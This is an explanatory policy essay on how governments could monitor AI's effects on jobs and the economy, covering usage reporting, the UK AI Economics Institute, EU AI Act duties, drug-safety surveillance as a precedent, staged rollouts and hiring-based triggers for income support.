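In July 2026, more than 200 researchers and economists called on governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions to address AI's economic impact. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) reports that the group included 15 Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An institution of this kind would need to link developers' usage data with data on what happens to firms and workers, and pass the results to someone who can act on them.

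Existing proposals cover different parts of public monitoring. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments link records of AI use to records of its effects. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports from the public. Participants in the Brussels workshop that Goodger and Wierzbicka describe chose indicators for the European Union. The UK has founded an AI Economics Institute, and two American senators want employers to report job changes that AI causes.

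| Proposal | What it would collect | Who would hold it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Use of models, use of applications, effects and incidents | AI companies and governments | Governments change rules or safeguards |
| Dai and colleagues | People's reports about one system | The developer, a customer or an outside body | Action once the reports meet a set condition |
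| Brussels workshop | Junior vacancies, exposure and adoption, firm structure, labour's share of GDP | A unit in the European Commission | Public dashboards |
| AI Economics Institute | Official statistics and data that companies volunteer | The UK government | Advice to ministers |
| American bill | Layoffs, hires and unfilled posts due to AI | The Department of Labor | Public reports |

### Connecting use to effects

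Companies that host models usually know which industries use them, and application makers know what people do with each product, but neither sees most of the effects. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect totals from both, such as the volume of requests by industry and region, and use them alongside surveys and economic statistics.

Suppose a company that hosts AI models reports that requests from law firms in Leeds have tripled in a year. The maker of the firms' drafting software reports that most of these requests are for complete first drafts, and tax records show that the firms hired 15% fewer trainees. In a single city, the fall in hiring could have many causes. With the same three figures for forty cities, officials could check whether hiring fell most where AI use grew most. They would still have to consider whether firms turned to AI because they couldn't find trainees.

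Companies could object that a breakdown by industry may show competitors where demand is unmet, and that users expect their conversations to stay private. Company reports would also miss use by firms that run openly available models on their own computers, because no outside host can report it.

Governments can request data from companies or legally require it. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives totals from payment companies. Voluntary arrangements are flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies on the best terms with government may provide the most information. They note that the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the statistics office require businesses to submit specified data. Britain could therefore probably obtain some AI usage figures without a new law.

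### Reports from the public

Dai and colleagues propose a scheme in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if they show a pattern it has defined beforehand. A developer that runs the scheme can fix its product but may ignore the results. An outside administrator has less information and no control over the product, so it has to rely on publicity or the courts.

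Two American systems show why combining the reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement or legislation that came from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System looks for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and has uncovered several that doctors later confirmed.

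Reporting can also measure economic effects if people know which system affects them. Drivers for ride-hailing apps gave their pay records to the FairFare project, which calculated average pay and helped the drivers organize and influence legislation. But a graduate who never gets an interview doesn't know whether AI did the work she applied for, or which company's model did it, so she has nothing to report. A trainee who has stopped drafting contracts could at least report that change, which few official statistics would show.

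### The European indicators

The participants in Brussels warned that even their four chosen indicators vary in reliability and in how clearly they can be linked to AI. Junior vacancies should react early, because an employer can stop advertising jobs long before it lays anyone off. But vacancies also react to interest rates, and many firms hire without advertising.

Labour's share of GDP would react very little at first. Suppose pay makes up 60% of GDP, and junior staff in exposed occupations receive 1% of all pay. If a fifth of their pay becomes profit, labour's share falls from 60% to 59.88%. Statisticians often revise the figure by more than that. This indicator is useful for detecting a large and lasting change in who receives the income, but several years of graduates could be affected before it moved clearly.

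Goodger and Wierzbicka want the Commission's employment department to publish live dashboards, working with the EU's vocational training agency and its AI Office. The Commission has committed to set up an expert group on AI and the labour market, whose tasks include finding better early-warning tools.

### The AI Economics Institute

The UK Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the AI Economics Institute on 8 June 2026. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it is the first government-backed institute of its kind. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute follows the approach of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and it combines civil servants with researchers from outside government.

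The institute has two functions. One is to build the evidence base, which includes linking public and private data, running its own studies, and giving departments dashboards that show AI's effects by region, industry and social group. The other is to develop models and scenarios, which the UK government wants to cover different ways the economy might adjust as well as different speeds of adoption. Its list of questions includes how AI changes the tasks within jobs, whether new firms enter a market, and how income divides between workers and owners. Most of these questions concern second-order adaptation.

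The institute will depend on other organisations' data to answer these questions. Britain's tax authority has monthly pay records for nearly every employee, but they don't include occupation, so the institute couldn't use them to tell a trainee solicitor from a receptionist of the same age at the same firm. So far the government has promised only to explore which tax and statistical data the institute could use. The institute also inherits a data partnership with LinkedIn, which could supply some of the missing job titles.

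The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists 33 organizations that have agreed to share information on how they use AI at work. They include BT, Rolls-Royce and the law firm Linklaters, whose experience with junior lawyers could be especially useful. Some, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, sell AI products. The organizations volunteered and most are large, so they are a poor guide to the experience of small accountancy practices or of firms that regret buying AI.

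Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement with the government when the institute opened. They promised to share insights about AI use in the UK, including by "building on data and analysis already published by labs". The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. The statement doesn't commit the companies to release any particular data, so they still largely control what the institute can learn from them.

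The institute's founding papers set out plans and questions. The institute has also absorbed the government's Future of Work Unit, which had run a pilot study with the AI Security Institute. According to the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work*, the pilot measured AI's effect on productivity in common tasks, using a representative sample of British workers, which is a better sample than a developer's customers. But this is a first-order effect, and the institute would need to follow workplaces for years to see how they reorganize.

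In November, the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister's answer, in the UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), mentioned an additional £23 million for the AI Economics Institute in the October Budget, a taskforce and several training schemes. He gave no figures for graduate or entry-level jobs and named no threshold for further government action. Shortly before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs, which may be part of the £23 million. It also announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. These sums may cover different periods, but the government is clearly spending much more on testing models than on studying their economic effects.

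The institute has no power to set policy. The Office of Technology Assessment had none either, but it answered to both parties in Congress. The institute answers to the government, which bases the institute's research questions on its own priorities and plans to publish only "selected analysis". The government also wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and it launched the institute at a summit on AI adoption, so ministers might be slow to publish bad news. Fixed publication dates, which British official statistics already have, would make delays harder.

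The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes a plan to open the institute to cooperation with the G7, but only to share information and evidence where this serves British interests. If G7 members measured AI adoption in the same way, researchers could compare countries where it spread at different speeds.

### What companies must report by law

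The EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring after release. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Software that sorts job applications counts as high-risk. Its provider would have to watch for signs that it rejects women unfairly, but not for a fall in the number of recruiters its customers employ. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

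Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but these do not include a fall in trainee posts. Serious incidents are deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also agree to monitor their models after release to find out whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. They can collect user feedback and incident reports, for example, and they give outside evaluators access. The monitoring therefore covers an economic effect only if the developer has first identified it as a systemic risk. Neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to track prices, wages or hiring.

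In the United States, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they left unfilled for the same reason. The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

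The bill's coverage of unfilled posts may be its most useful part, because the companies Anthropic interviewed had mostly reduced hiring and seldom laid people off. But the bill leaves each employer to decide what AI caused. New York State has asked a similar question on its mass-layoff form since March 2025, and for most of the first year no employer answered yes. An employer also can't report the jobs that its use of AI removes at other firms. It would be more useful to require employers to report the number of vacancies and hires by age and occupation, along with the AI tools they use, and let researchers estimate what AI caused.

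### How drug regulators find a side effect

Supporters of monitoring often cite drug safety as the precedent. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes it as the closest parallel for harms that build up over months of using AI, such as losing a skill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an unusually good system for monitoring drug safety, called Sentinel. Congress ordered its creation in 2007, and it became fully operational in 2016.

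Insurers and hospital groups keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program and receives totals, so it can study millions of patients without collecting their files.

A typical study compares people who have just begun to take the drug with people who have just begun a different treatment for the same condition, because people who take nothing are often healthier. The researchers then match the two groups on age, illnesses and other medicines, usually with a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would receive the drug.

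Suppose 50,000 people take each drug, and 90 on the new drug have a serious bleed, compared with 60 on the old one. That is 1.5 times as many, or an extra 60 cases per 100,000 people. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 70 such studies.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows why regulators need a comparison. After it went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older drug, also causes bleeding, but doctors were used to that and seldom reported it. In 2012 a pilot version of Sentinel found that new users of dabigatran bled no more often than new users of warfarin, and the FDA left its advice unchanged. That first answer was incomplete, even with good records. In 2014 a study of older patients with better matching found fewer strokes with dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut.

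A signal about a rotavirus vaccine did lead to action. Researchers compared each infant's first three weeks after a dose with the same infant's next three weeks. They found up to about 1.5 extra cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses. In 2013 the FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label but kept the vaccine on the market because its benefits were much larger than this risk. The agency could also have required more research, restricted the vaccine's use or withdrawn it.

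### Why the method fails for AI

Drug studies depend on dated prescriptions, but there is no equivalent record of when an accountant starts using a chatbot on her own phone. A drug's formula also stays the same, while an office may use three versions of a model in a year. Outcomes are harder to find too, because a doctor enters a bleed in a patient's file, but nobody records a firm's decision not to hire a trainee.

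Better records could fix much of this, but they could not provide a comparison group unaffected by AI, because AI also affects people who don't use it, as the Danish study found.

A well-known medical case of this problem is a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, where people who received a placebo were also less likely to fall ill if many of their neighbours were vaccinated. Their rate of cholera was about 7 per 1,000 in areas where few people were vaccinated and 1.5 per 1,000 where many were. If the researchers had compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people only within high-coverage areas, they would have badly underestimated the vaccine's effect. They discovered the protection from neighbours' vaccination by comparing areas with different levels of coverage.

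Economists can do the same with towns, but the comparison will show only the effect of additional AI use, not AI's total effect. Suppose junior hiring falls by 14% in towns where 30% of firms use AI and by 18% where 60% do. Extending that trend back to a town without AI gives a fall of 10%. High interest rates could be responsible for that 10%, or AI could have lowered hiring everywhere because firms in every town expect to need fewer juniors. No town without AI exists to help economists tell which explanation is right.

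Comparing each firm with its own past, as the vaccine researchers did with infants, doesn't help much either. A firm may take years to reorganize, and interest rates, clients and competitors all change in that time. The vaccine researchers had fewer other changes to account for, because an obstruction appears within days of a dose and little else in an infant's life changes in six weeks.

### Releasing a model in stages

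A developer could create comparison groups by releasing a product in some places before others. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 by model size, publishing four sizes between February and November 2019 to give people time to study the risk of misuse. Everyone received each size at the same time, so the release didn't allow comparisons between places.

Staged introductions have worked well for measuring AI's effects inside companies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant at different times, and found that the assistant raised productivity by about 15%. To measure adaptation across a market, researchers would have to vary how many competing firms have the tool.

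In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and his colleagues randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer intensive job-search help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible young unemployed graduates, then chose the recipients at random. Those who got help found stable jobs more often than those in the same area who didn't, but part of the gain came at the expense of the others, especially where jobs were scarce. In a trial that randomised only individuals, the whole difference would have looked like a benefit.

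A developer could likewise offer a contract-drafting agent to none of the law firms in some regions, half in others and all in the rest. Firms that had to wait could buy a rival's product, so developers would need to coordinate. Competition authorities would probably object unless the law required that coordination. Users also get around regional limits. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that hide a user's location.

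The delay would also have to be long. Six months might show what happens to prices and workloads but would show very little about hiring, because many law firms choose their trainees two years ahead. A longer delay would cost the waiting firms more and give them a stronger reason to evade it.

Public support for AI would be easier to introduce in stages. The British government is spending more than £200 million on adoption, including workplace trials, starting with legal services, and £5 million for each of its AI Growth Zones. If more towns apply for a scheme than it can fund, the government could choose among them by lottery. The institute could then follow hiring, pay and new businesses in the winning and losing towns for several years. Firms in the losing towns would still use AI, so the comparison would measure only the effect of extra adoption, but the government needs to know that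 effect because it is paying for the extra adoption.

### Building the capacity to adapt

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and his colleagues argue that controls on which AI systems exist, and who can use them, block useful work and will become harder to maintain as more developers reach a given capability. They therefore want society to reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage afterwards. Society would repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and put them into practice, with monitoring supplying the evidence for each round.

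Their main examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of control to AI decision-makers, where it is fairly clear what counts as harm. The idea is harder to apply to a law firm that uses AI lawfully to offer cheaper contracts. Such use should not necessarily be prevented, so the response would consist mostly of remedies such as income support and retraining. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), an American think tank, similarly suggests that workers may need help to adapt more than they need restrictions on AI.

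Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a related argument in 2025 about the misuse of AI, such as for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A new capability is expensive at first, and only a few developers have it, but the cost then falls until many people can afford it. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to prepare.

For jobs, the buffer depends on wages. Suppose the first model that can do a junior's £300 task costs £3,000 to run. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the model will match the junior's price after one year. If it falls threefold each year, that will take just over two years. A student who starts a law degree in England needs about five years to qualify as a solicitor. Slow adoption would extend the buffer, but probably not enough for a warning to reach students before they choose a course. A government could change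 unemployment benefits within the buffer if it had a plan ready.

### Agreeing on a trigger

Critics object that monitoring only records harm unless people agree beforehand what will trigger a response. Without that agreement, officials who see a 12% fall in junior hiring can always wait for another year of data, especially if acting would be expensive. The bank complaints support this objection, and Hong Kong's environmental monitoring shows that people can agree on a response in advance.

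A trigger doesn't always require proof that AI is responsible. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the share of insured workers claiming it reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the previous two years, whatever the cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, required an investigation of whether trade had contributed to the losses. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. Support for people who lose work to AI would require the same kind of investigation, but investigators would have worse evidence.

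Income support can therefore start before anyone knows why hiring has fallen. Changes to training should wait for studies of the cause, because cutting places on law courses would leave too few lawyers if hiring recovered.

A trigger meant to help beginners would have to be based on hiring, because benefit claims miss most of them. Setting the trigger level involves a trade-off. Suppose law firms in one region usually take on 1,000 trainees a year, and the number varies at random with a standard deviation of 80. The government promises to pay for extra training places if hiring falls a set percentage below 1,000.

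| Fall that triggers action | False alarms in normal years | Chance of detecting a true 12% fall in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 60% |
| 15% | 3% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 16% |

A 20% trigger would almost never waste money, but it would usually miss the first year of a serious decline. At 10%, the government would pay for unnecessary places about once every ten years, which seems reasonable if the places are cheap and useful anyway. The AI Economics Institute could calculate a table like this from real hiring records. Ministers would have to choose the trigger and set aside the money before they knew whether hiring would fall.
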